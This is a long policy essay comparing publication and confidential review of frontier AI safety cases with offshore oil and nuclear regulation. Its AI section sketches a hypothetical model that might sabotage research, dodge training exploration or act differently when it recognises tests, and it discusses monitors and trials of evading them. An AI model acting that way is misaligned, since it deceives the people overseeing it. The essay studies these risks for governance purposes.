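# Publishing frontier AI safety arguments or keeping them for confidential review

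## What a safety argument contains and who might read it

A safety case is an organised written argument, backed by evidence, for why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to fields as varied as cars, healthcare and high-rise building. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A company that trains these models, called a frontier developer, may write a safety case to show that a new model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. The looser term "safety argument" covers any written reasoning to that effect, whatever its form.

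The developer could publish the whole safety argument, send it in confidence to a regulator, show it to a few outside reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, or combine these options. Much of the disagreement about which to choose arises because the passages that would persuade a sceptical reader are often ones the developer has reason to withhold.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including which model it covers, who may use it and how, how long the argument lasts, and what changes would require a new one. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The arguments break down the claim that the system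 meets these objectives into sub-claims that, if all true, imply it. The evidence supports the sub-claims with test results, expert judgements, mathematical models and records of how the company operates. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

The argument connecting the evidence to the top claim separates a safety case from a set of test scores. A reviewer has to check whether the sub-claims together establish the top claim and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim, and can do neither if the developer never wrote down the connecting steps. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describe the same structure more briefly. They ask for a precise claim of what "safe" means, evidence, and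 an argument linking the two.

A safety case informs a decision, such as whether to release a model. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides. A safety case differs from a frontier AI framework, the standing document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its models. For a safety case, the developer has to argue that one particular model is safe, and to justify the procedure as well.

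Feakins and his co-authors, who come from safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, engineers build the safety case from the first design onwards and keep it current until the system retires. They say the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release, and they warn of "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its authors already believed. A safety case that followed a model from its first design would contain far more about how the company trains its models, and so far more that the company would want to hide. There is also disagreement over whether developers should write safety cases at all, or instead write risk reports, which need not conclude that a model is safe.

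### An invented example

Most early arguments for AI safety are that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. This argument fails once models are capable enough. Developers then need an alignment safety case, which is an argument that a model will not cause serious harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend, even though it could.

The most detailed attempt at a safety argument is hypothetical. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI research agent inside an AI company that could sabotage research, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. The argument then needs four claims: that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game, that such play is honest except in a small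 share of cases, that continued training keeps this share small while the agent is in use, and that the company can tolerate that many errors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make this argument strongly. Among other things, they know of no reliable way to show that a model explored its options fully in training, since it might have avoided some to keep them from being reinforced.

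A much simpler invented example makes the disclosure problem easier to see. Suppose a company wants to let a new model, M, run experiments for its safety team for six months. The company's safety case might look like this.

| Line of the safety case | What the developer would want to withhold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: M will not sabotage safety research inside the company | Nothing | |
| Sub-claim 1: training rewarded honest research. Evidence: the training method, the rules for filtering data, the computing power used | Nearly all of the evidence | Competitors could copy it |
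| Sub-claim 2: M sabotages at most 1 task in 1,000. Evidence: no sabotage in 3,000 test tasks, each with a planted opportunity | The tasks, though not the count | Later models could learn to recognise them; some tasks involve cyberattack methods |
| Sub-claim 3: a monitoring system catches nine attempts in ten. Evidence: trials in which staff tried to get past it | The successful tricks, perhaps the catch rate | An intruder, or a later model, could use them |
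| Sub-claim 4: what slips through does no serious harm, because staff repeat important experiments. Evidence: research logs, interviews | Names, conversations, unpublished research | Privacy; competitors |
| Assumptions: M behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test; nobody steals or alters the model | How the company stores and guards the model | Thieves could use it |
| Decision: allow M to work for the safety team for six months | Nothing | |

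The numbers in the argument depend on one another, which matters for redaction. If the tests are a fair sample of M's real work, a model that sabotages one task in 1,000 would still get through all 3,000 tests without sabotage about one time in twenty, since 0.999 to the power 3,000 is roughly 0.05. So one in 1,000 is about the lowest upper bound on the sabotage rate that the tests can support at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, M would commit about 20 acts of sabotage if it performed 20,000 tasks in six months. The monitor should catch 18 of them, and the top claim then depends on staff noticing the other two.

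If the monitor's catch rate were redacted, an outside reader could follow the calculation only as far as 20. That redaction would be material, meaning that the missing content would affect a competent reader's judgement of the conclusion. The names of the people interviewed could be removed without affecting that judgement. Withholding the test tasks would be more of a problem, because the whole calculation assumes that they resemble real work and that M cannot tell them apart from it. A reader who is not allowed to see the tasks has to take both assumptions on trust.

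### Kinds of sensitive content

The right-hand column of the table mixes several sorts of worry, and they do not all justify the same degree of secrecy.

Trade secrets are the most familiar kind of sensitive information. A trade secret has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Training methods, data filtering and computing budgets all qualify. A leak mainly harms the developer, which is a reason to withhold the details from competitors but a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator or a reviewer with no stake in a rival. The amount disclosed also matters. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study of outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, that some training data is a concern mainly when shared in bulk, so a reviewer could look at a sample.

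An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Such hazards matter most in arguments about misuse, where the evidence may include tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A safety case that covers only alignment contains less hazardous information, although the 3,000 tasks in the example include some. Security details are a separate concern. They include how the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), where its monitoring has gaps, and who holds which permissions. Publishing them could help a thief or a saboteur, and the damage would extend well beyond the company.

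Private data appears in logs, interviews and users' conversations, but it is usually easy to remove without weakening the argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) judges that disclosing the vast majority of the information people want from developers would not undermine privacy.

The last kind has no close counterpart in older industries. Developers train models on text from the open web, so a published account of how a company tests and monitors its models may end up in the next model's training data. The forum post *The operational security failure in Anthropic's RSP v3*, about that company's safety framework, warns that an adversarial model could emerge from training having already absorbed "the playbook designed to contain it". This argument is based on how training works and doesn't establish how much a model would gain in practice. It is consistent with Buhl, Sett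 and colleagues' concern that models may strategically change their behaviour to pass tests. If the worry is sound, it counts against putting test details on the web, but hardly against showing them to a reviewer who doesn't post them there.

A company may also redact a passage simply because it is embarrassing, a motive that never appears in a list of legitimate grounds. The sentence "the monitor missed one attempt in ten" is both a security detail and an admission, and a reader who sees only a black bar cannot tell which was the reason for removing it. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but no right to remove findings because they are unfavourable.

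### From full publication to a closed file

The most open option is for the developer to publish the whole argument, so that anyone can test it. A less open option is to publish it with redactions. The developer can mark these, showing readers where something is missing and perhaps why, or leave them unmarked, which makes the text look complete when it isn't. For reports by outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest that someone who has read the full version state publicly whether the redactions are material to the conclusions.

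A developer or reviewer can disclose less by publishing a summary instead of the full argument. A summary can give the conclusion, the main findings and the limits of the review, but it seldom lets a reader retrace the reasoning. They can disclose still less by stating only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues think this could create a false sense of security if people assume that taking part in a review means passing it. In the most confidential arrangement, a regulator or reviewer reads the full text, while the public learns nothing about its contents and may not even know that it exists.

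*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) favours a mixture of publication and confidential review. Developers who must withhold evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and where possible give trusted outside reviewers controlled access to it. In the invented example, the company would publish all four sub-claims, tell readers that sub-claim 3 depends on a measured catch rate, and show the trials to a reviewer, so the public would at least know where the argument could fail.

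The developer usually decides what to remove from a safety argument before publication. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal procedure for hazardous research findings. For each restriction, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert signs a record of who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether partial release would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and the date or condition for re-evaluation. If anyone contests the decision, a second committee reviews it, with at least half its members new to the question. This procedure makes named people accountable for each deletion. The re-evaluation date matters because a security gap stops being sensitive once the company has closed it.

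The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. A safety argument that a developer gives to an agency in confidence may therefore become public unless one of the Act's exemptions covers it.

### The case for publication and the case for confidentiality

Publishing a safety argument brings in more readers, who find more mistakes. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have money at stake. Outsiders do not share the assumptions that have come to seem normal inside a company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it publishes its own draft arguments where it can partly because open discussion lets researchers scrutinise and improve them together. People in computer security have long debated whether a system is safer when attackers do not know its design. *The Pitfalls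 of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws the parallel with AI, pointing to community input and public trust, among other things. The parallel is imperfect because engineers can often patch a published software flaw quickly, but nobody yet knows how to patch a model's aims with the same confidence.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues list several ways confidential review by a regulator can go wrong. Judging a safety case requires subjective decisions, which leave room for the regulator to favour the company unduly. Regulators depend on the industry for much of their information, and may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract people who can assess frontier models. If the safety cases stay secret, third parties cannot easily tell whether the regulator is reviewing them properly. Publication would let them check, and would also let the public compare what a company promised with what it did.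 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that transparency alone does not repair harm, but finds that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because journalists, academics and civil society can examine the material alongside governments.

Keeping safety arguments confidential helps protect sensitive content from misuse and theft, and it may also make companies more candid. A company that expects to publish may write to satisfy its lawyers, leave out doubtful experiments and avoid commissioning a review that might find something bad. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators come to hold legally relevant records, which a court can order them to disclose. One court, for example, made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They fear that this risk will discourage companies from taking part in evaluations or limit the access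 they allow. The concern is plausible but hard to test, because that would require comparing the frank and public versions of the same argument.

Confidential reviewers can also see fuller evidence, including raw transcripts, failed safeguards and the test tasks themselves. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), an argument addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, cites medical ethics boards and classified peer review as precedents for a small trusted group that examines material that cannot be published. It concedes that such a group could have conflicts of interest or leak information. Outside reviewers may also soften their findings if they depend on the developer for access or future work, so Charnock and colleagues want them to keep editorial control of their reports and declare their conflicts.

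### No agreed measure of alignment

Specialists do not agree on what evidence shows that a model is aligned. If they did, a regulator could compare a confidential filing with a known standard, and outsiders would need to trust only that it had done so honestly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concluded that a safety case could not rest mainly on alignment arguments, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong one or whether that was possible. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list basic open problems, including how to word the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. AISI found that researchers disagreed widely about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures.

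This makes approval a judgement call for a regulator working alone. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the case for M, one satisfied by the clean test record and the other convinced that M recognised the tests. If only one of them works for the regulator, the decision depends on which one it is. That is a strong reason to have more than one reader, though the additional readers need not be the general public.

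Publishing a safety argument can mislead readers when the evidence is weak. Behavioural tests show what a model did on particular tasks, and Barrett and colleagues argue that such tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision. A specialist who reads "no sabotage in 3,000 tests" will ask what the tests were and whether the model could recognise them. Most other people will read it as proof of safety, so a company can reassure them without saying anything false.

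## Offshore oil and gas: safety cases read by the regulator and not by the public

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British part of the North Sea, started a pump that was still under maintenance. The explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people, the worst toll of any offshore accident. Britain responded by making each operator argue in writing that its installation was safe. The regulator reads that argument and workforce representatives may read it too, but the public does not. The offshore industry now has more than thirty years' experience of confidential review.

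### The inquiry into Piper Alpha

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before it exploded. *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), a critique of the British system by the American law professor Rena Steinzor, quotes Cullen's verdict that the visits were "superficial to the point of being of little use". The inspectors had missed obvious defects. Cullen blamed a shortage of inspectors and poor guidance, but also doubted whether that type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety.

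The department had a conflict of interest too, because it also sponsored the oil industry. After the report, the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety. Ministers then made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, which required a safety case for each installation. By February 1994, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), HSE had agreed with the industry on 61 priority safety cases, known as "exemplars", and planned to judge at least one from every operator as soon as possible.

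Cullen had described a weak regulator, and the remedy was a more independent one with better documents to read.

### From submission to acceptance

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The company that operates a production platform or owns a drilling rig must prepare its safety case. The company must show that its management system can keep it within the law, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has assessed those risks and chosen suitable measures to control them. An independent verifier also reports on the equipment that safety depends on. The company must consider any reservations the verifier has before declaring that its list of this equipment and its plans for maintaining it are suitable.

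The company sends the safety case to the "competent authority", which is HSE and the responsible government minister acting jointly. It must do this at least six months before a production platform starts operating, or at least three months before a drilling rig moves into place. The authority can demand more information or changes, and the installation may not operate until the authority accepts the safety case.

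After its safety case is accepted, the company remains responsible for safety and must follow the procedures it described. Ignoring them is a criminal offence, subject to narrow defences. Material changes to the safety case also need acceptance. The company must thoroughly review the whole document at least every five years, but it has to send the authority only a summary of the review and its results. The interval was three years until 2005, when, Steinzor notes, HSE relaxed it and also allowed a safety case to last for the life of an installation without a fresh submission. A regulator may therefore go many years without having to reread the full text.

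The regulator has strong powers if it chooses to examine a safety case. Under the 2015 regulations, it can order a review or revision at any time, and if it rejects the revision, it can suspend the safety case, which shuts the installation down. A company can appeal to the minister, but any hearing takes place in private.

Much of the argument in a safety case is about when a company may stop adding protection. British law requires the company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it must adopt a further measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under HSE guidance that Steinzor cites, a worker's yearly risk of death should not exceed one in 1,000. The guidance values a life at £1 million and generally sets the cost of averting a death at six times that.

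The factor of six can determine whether a company has to install a safety measure. Suppose a new valve would lower the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 5 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, for 20 years. It would save 0.2 lives on average (100 × 0.0001 × 20). At £1 million a life, the benefit is £200,000. With the factor of six, the company should be ready to spend up to £1.2 million. A valve costing £500,000 might therefore be optional on the first calculation and required on the second. Steinzor treats £1 million as the limit on what a company has to spend, which seems to leave out the factor in the guidance she cites. If people could read the safety cases, anyone could settle such a disagreement by looking at how operators do the calculation.

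### What the workforce and the public may see

The regulations require the company to keep a copy of its current safety case on the installation and another at an address in Great Britain, neither of which is a public register. Because there is no public version, nobody has to decide in advance what to remove. Anyone may ask HSE for a safety case under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, and HSE would then have to decide what to withhold under exemptions that cover, among other things, commercial interests, national security and people's safety. This gives the public much weaker access than a duty to publish would, because a requester has to know which document to ask for and may receive only part of it.

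The workforce has a firmer right to see the safety case. Workers on an installation elect safety representatives by secret ballot, each for a constituency of between three and 40 people. Since 1992, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* have entitled each representative to see the safety case and to receive a written summary of its main features, including any repairs due and their deadlines. Representatives can also have copies of the particular parts they need to do the job. The company must also consult them while it prepares the safety case.

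Under these rules, employers cannot withhold the safety case from representatives to protect commercial secrets. They may withhold other information if its release would cause "substantial injury" to the business for reasons unrelated to health and safety.

Representatives know how the installation runs from day to day, which is knowledge that a regulator or outside expert can't easily supply. If a company claims in its safety case that an emergency valve closes within a set number of seconds, HSE's specialist can judge whether that is fast enough, but the technician who tests the valve knows whether it closes that fast and whether anyone has tested it lately. Representatives can also act on what they read. They may inspect any part of the installation, normally once every three months, and take advice from people elsewhere. If two or more of them see an imminent risk of serious injury, they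 can report it in writing to a government inspector, and the installation's manager must also send a report.

The people with this access are also the most likely to die if the argument is wrong, so they have a strong reason to read it. Employees at an AI company could bring similar inside knowledge to a safety argument, but most of the people at risk from a dangerous model would be outside the company and have no representative inside it.

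HSE's *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, a note for inspectors on enforcing the rules, says that companies have not always consulted workers effectively about changes to safety cases. It also raises a concern about whether safety representatives, especially contractors, get enough time off for the work. The time matters because safety cases can be long. Steinzor cites a consultant's estimate of 390 to 610 pages for a medium-sized North Sea platform.

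Fear is another obstacle, because a legal right to read a safety case is less useful to someone who expects to suffer for criticising it. Hazards, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, reported that Tim Yeo, who chaired the parliamentary committee on energy, wanted operators to make it easier for staff to raise concerns without intimidation. In 2026 Hazards reported that a survey of 500 offshore workers in Australia had found that some felt pressure from managers not to raise safety concerns. Unions publicised the survey while campaigning for stronger protections, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

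### Steinzor's objection and the replies

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, caused a catastrophic oil spill. Several experts urged the United States to copy the British system, and the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a safety case with each new application for a drilling lease, but it did not become law. Steinzor argued against the idea because BP had long operated in the North Sea, and British rules had evidently not given it a safety culture strong enough to carry over to its operations elsewhere.

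Her first objection to secrecy was that she could not read any safety cases, and so could not tell whether they changed what happened offshore. She suspected that they were too abstract, useful for deciding which equipment to buy but of little help in maintaining it or teaching workers to use it. In the United States, government auditors and inspectors general might have checked. By her account, Britain had no equivalent for offshore oil, and secrecy prevented academics and public interest groups from doing the checking themselves.

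She also thought a closed system would conflict with American law and practice. Permits under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which she considered the closest American equivalent of safety cases, are always open to the public. She wanted the government to require the best available fail-safe technology and to open companies' compliance documents to auditors, campaigners, insurers and investors. A closed system also relies on the regulator having enough staff to review safety cases, and the American regulator had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities.

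Steinzor somewhat overstates the secrecy. She writes that a worker representative may see the whole document only "in limited circumstances", but the regulations entitle every elected representative to see it. The limits apply to taking copies. Her main point still holds, because a representative on one platform can't easily compare its safety case with others or judge whether the regulator is consistent.

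The regime's defenders mainly pointed out that no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha had happened in British waters since. They also argued that a company learns more by working out its own hazards than by ticking boxes on a government list. Hazards quotes Yeo calling the regulatory system "robust" after the reforms that followed Piper Alpha, although he warned companies against cut-and-paste plans for oil spills. These arguments support safety cases, but they would hold just as well if the documents were public. Some reasons for withholding parts of the documents, such as the risk of helping a saboteur, do carry over from other fields, but nuclear regulators face that risk too and still publish some safety reports with security details removed.

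Ken Arnold, an adviser at the engineering firm WorleyParsons, also opposed safety cases in America, but for different reasons than Steinzor. He thought the industry did not need another layer of analysis and documentation, so publishing the documents would not have satisfied him.

### What the record shows about faults

The best evidence on how confidential review performed comes from HSE. It was worried about ageing platforms and inexperienced new owners, so it inspected 100 installations under Key Programme 3 and published the results in 2007. Steinzor reports that the physical plant was in poor condition on more than half of them. Inspectors also tested the ventilation systems that should seal off a crew's refuge from smoke and gas, and 64 per cent of those tests found some degree of failure. Companies relied too heavily on theoretical risk assessments to compensate for worn-out equipment.

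All this happened under rules that required the regulator to accept a safety case before an installation could operate, so reviewing the documents had not kept the plant in good order. But most of these faults were physical, and a member of the public reading about a ventilation system would not have discovered that it leaked. Inspectors found the leak by testing the system, and a worker on the platform might already have known about it.

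Another finding bears more directly on secrecy. Performance standards are the targets that safety equipment has to meet, and some companies used generic ones. One company used the same standard on all its installations, even where their systems differed. Someone comparing several of its safety cases could have spotted this without visiting an installation. In America, the Associated Press found that BP's spill plan for the Gulf discussed the effects on walruses, which do not live there, and listed a dead man among the experts to consult, but it found this only after the Deepwater Horizon spill, too late to help. The plan was not a safety case, but it shows the kind of carelessness a journalist can catch.

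HSE did publish the overall results of Key Programme 3, and Steinzor relies heavily on them in criticizing the British system. Outsiders could therefore learn that the regime had serious problems, but they could not check the safety case for any particular platform.

Accident statistics are weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy. Steinzor gives unaudited figures that drilling companies voluntarily reported to their trade association for 2007 to 2009. Over those three years, American waters had about 5.8 recordable incidents per million hours worked and European waters about 4.8. There were five deaths in American waters and one in European waters. But over similar total hours, Europe had 171 injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, while the United States had 108. The European figures also include countries other than Britain, and Steinzor adds that minor injuries are a poor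 guide to the risk of a major explosion. Even a clear difference would not isolate the effect of secrecy, since the two systems also differed in their rules, inspectors and equipment. A fair test would compare British platforms that had published safety cases with those that had not.

### Australia's two disclosure rules

Australia comes closer to such a comparison because one regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), assesses both companies' safety cases and their environment plans but publishes only the environment plans. An environment plan describes how an activity could harm the environment and what the company will do about it.

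Safety cases fall under Australia's offshore safety regulations. According to NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management*, only a registered operator may submit one, and the operator must first agree with NOPSEMA on the scope of validation, an independent check. The public has no opportunity to comment. NOPSEMA is subject to freedom of information law and says it has 30 days to answer a request, plus up to 30 more if it must consult a third party.

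Environmental law already had a tradition of public comment. NOPSEMA's *Assessment process* explains that when the government streamlined offshore approvals, it created a document called an offshore project proposal so that the public could still examine a development early, as it could under the general environmental statute. Regulations made in 2019 extended disclosure to environment plans to make the oil and gas sector more transparent, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Regulatory changes to make environment plans public*. The split between public environmental documents and confidential safety cases also roughly follows who could be harmed. An explosion mainly threatens the crew, while a spill or a seismic survey can affect fishing communities, coastal residents and wildlife.

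NOPSEMA puts environment plans for exploration online after only an administrative check. It starts its formal assessment once the company has resubmitted the plan after the comment period. Environmental Defenders Office's *Your right to comment on and challenge an Environment Plan* (2026), a guide from an Australian legal group, says that anyone may comment for 30 days and that some people can later challenge NOPSEMA's decision in the Federal Court. The company therefore sees the objections before NOPSEMA decides, and can change its plan in response. It is harder to establish how often comments lead to real improvements.

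The volume of comment and the cost of litigation are easier to see. In August 2023, Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA* page reported 20,000 submissions against a single seismic project by the company TGS. The following month it reported that a temporary court order would cost the oil company Woodside more than US$21 million. It also reported that NOPSEMA had approved only five environment plans between the start of the litigation and the end of October. In 2025 Energy News Bulletin covered a doctors' group's challenge to NOPSEMA's acceptance of plans for Woodside's Scarborough gas project, and a separate claim that NOPSEMA had failed to check whether Santos could pay to dismantle its Reindeer facilities.

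The Santos claim, if correct, identifies something the regulator missed, which public scrutiny should be able to do. Other disputes are weaker evidence about public scrutiny. Raelene Cooper, a traditional custodian, won her case over seismic blasting for Scarborough because the company had not consulted adequately. A duty to consult affected people is different from a duty to publish, and a court could enforce it even if the plan had stayed confidential. The Climate Litigation Database's entry, *Cooper v National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority & ors*, lists the case among suits against governments over the extraction of natural resources. Many people who object to a gas project want to stop it, however carefully the company has written its plan. Publishing safety cases would not necessarily produce as many lawsuits, since few people oppose making a platform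 safer for its crew.

The comparison shows that a regulator can run public and confidential review at the same time for the same companies, and even for the same project. It also suggests that disclosure can bring heavy costs when the law gives critics a way to halt the work. It cannot show whether publication makes offshore operations safer, because the published plans and the unpublished safety cases cover different dangers.

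Even when a company's argument is published, the public does not see the regulator's reasoning unless the law requires the regulator to publish that too. After the court overturned its first approval of the seismic blasting, NOPSEMA approved the blasting again and allowed drilling to start. According to Government Career's *Offshore approval questioned*, the Environmental Defenders Office, which represented Cooper, complained that NOPSEMA had published no statement of reasons for either decision.

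## Nuclear power: published safety reports with security details removed

A company that wants to run a nuclear power station in the United States must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. The report describes the plant and how it would behave in an accident, such as the loss of its cooling water. These reports normally go into an online public library, unlike British offshore safety cases, which stay with the regulator. The NRC withholds details that could help an attacker, as well as trade secrets if the company can justify keeping them confidential.

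### How the NRC decides what to withhold

The main rule is section 2.390 of the NRC's regulations, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (eCFR). It makes documents about a licence public unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, much like those in FOIA, or the NRC finds another compelling reason to withhold them. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

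A company that wants to use this exemption must mark the pages and give its reason beside each passage. It must also send an affidavit, a sworn statement that specifies the harm that disclosure would do. A senior manager whose job includes reviewing such material must sign the affidavit. The company must, as far as possible, put the secret material in a separate document, which makes the rest easier to publish.

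The NRC then checks whether the information is secret. It considers whether the owner has kept it confidential, whether companies usually do so, and whether it is available in public sources. Even if the information is a trade secret, the NRC may still publish it if the public's right to know the basis for a decision outweighs the harm to the company's competitive position. When the NRC refuses a request to withhold information, it must give reasons and a date for publication. The company cannot then take the document back if the NRC has relied on it for an official decision.

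Under a rule like this, the AI company in the earlier example could black out its data-filtering rules only if one of its managers swore to the harm that publication would cause, and a regulator could still disagree. The paperwork seems tolerable. When the NRC revised the procedure, it wrote in the Federal Register (2003) that earlier commenters thought the existing process worked fairly well, although they found overly detailed marking rules cumbersome.

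Security details are easier to keep secret than commercial information. The NRC requires a sworn affidavit to justify withholding commercial information, but according to its *Protection of Sensitive Information*, it protects information about a plant's physical and cyber security without one. Separate rules cover Safeguards Information, a legal category for unclassified but sensitive details of how a plant defends itself, and the NRC does not allow it in its online library at all. Outsiders therefore get much less explanation for security redactions than for commercial ones.

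### What readers could see at Catawba

One application was to use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, at the Catawba nuclear plant. The applicant revised its security plan while the case was in progress. The public could find the new plan's cover letter in the NRC's library, but the plan itself was in a safeguards attachment that the library did not include. Readers could tell that the plan had changed but could not judge whether the new one was better.

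Technical passages can be missing too. The *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, lists company reports on calculating how a reactor would behave after losing its cooling water. Westinghouse had written a proprietary report in January 1970 and another in August 1971 with the same title but no proprietary label. Every report listed for Combustion Engineering, a rival manufacturer, was proprietary. Anyone could read the temperature limit that a Combustion Engineering reactor had to meet, but not the reports explaining how the company calculated that it met the limit. An outside engineer would probably have considered their absence a material redaction.

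Under section 2.390, the NRC may issue a protective order requiring a company to let the parties to a licensing hearing inspect its trade secrets, which the public cannot see. A reader typically agrees in writing not to disclose them. The hearing can go into closed session when someone introduces the material as evidence. If the NRC later decides that the information should be public, it must also release the transcript of the closed session.

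A person or group generally has to become a party to the case to see documents under a protective order, so an academic cannot simply ask for them. The NRC also has discretion over whether to require access. It is unclear how often these orders have helped anyone find a fault. People who read documents under them may not publish what they learned, so even a successful review could leave little public record.

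The Catawba case shows another weakness, which is that people with a right to see a confidential document can't ask for it if they don't know it exists. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group, was a party to the case and had help from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at UCS, wrote in a letter to the NRC, *Unbelievable, Unfair, Unwarranted, Unacceptable NRC Action* (2004), that the applicant had told neither the league nor the NRC's staff about the revised security plan, although the rules of the case required it to. His colleague Ed Lyman discovered the revision when he found the covering letter in the public library. This is one side's account, but it is a good reason to publish at least an index of confidential documents.

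### The dispute over emergency cooling

The best-documented test of what outsiders can contribute to nuclear safety is a public hearing on emergency cooling systems that the AEC opened in January 1972. These systems are meant to stop a reactor core from melting after a pipe breaks.

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon after the hearing and sympathetic to the critics, explains why large reactors needed an emergency cooling system. A large reactor held about 100 tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin rods clad in a zirconium alloy. Water flowing between the rods kept the cladding at about 600°F (316°C). If the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would still produce enough heat to melt the core. The emergency system had to flood the core again within about a minute.

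Designers relied mostly on simplified computer calculations to predict that emergency water would cool the core after a pipe broke. In November and December 1970, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested this on a small model. Steam swept the water out through the broken pipe before it could cool the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real reactor's system would fail, but the computer programs had predicted a different result, and companies relied on such programs to show that their reactors were safe.

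The AEC set up a task force and adopted interim criteria a few weeks later, in June 1971. The central criterion limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C). Every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria.

UCS, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had become involved while opposing a new reactor near Boston. Its team included the physicists Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. Its one nuclear engineer soon had to return to full-time teaching. Kendall later admitted that when the team wrote its first report, he was unsure of even the most basic differences between the two main reactor types.

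But they knew enough physics to check the AEC's assumptions. The AEC had assumed in its calculations that the core would keep its shape during an accident. In tests at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit. Swollen rods narrow the channels that cooling water flows through. Kendall calculated from Oak Ridge's data that about 85 per cent of the rods could help block 70 to 100 per cent of a channel. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, told AEC headquarters that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy.

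UCS did not need secret documents for this work. The American civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for years, although AEC reports could be hard to find.

### What came out at the hearing

Local licensing boards were reluctant to take up the question. An appeals court opinion on Justia describes one case in which opponents of a plant raised 31 safety objections and the board set only one for a hearing. The board treated ten others as challenges to AEC rules or to the cooling criteria, and reserved them for possible referral to the Commission. The AEC then decided to hold one national hearing on the criteria.

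The AEC's own employees made up the hearing board (Ford and Kendall, 1974). The Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals, opposed the criteria, with UCS as its technical arm. The coalition could question witnesses from the AEC's staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a group of electricity companies, but it could not compel anyone to testify or produce documents.

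The hearing board refused to release the AEC's internal memos. The Commission overruled it and released most of them after the coalition threatened to sue under FOIA. The AEC's staff later presented the release as voluntary and said participants had received far more than 50,000 pages. The coalition also received other documents by post in unmarked envelopes.

One memo was by Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that assessed reactor system performance, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. Less than a month before the AEC adopted the criteria, they warned the task force that system performance "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing". In his testimony, Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and said he thought reactors should run at reduced power until there was more experimental evidence.

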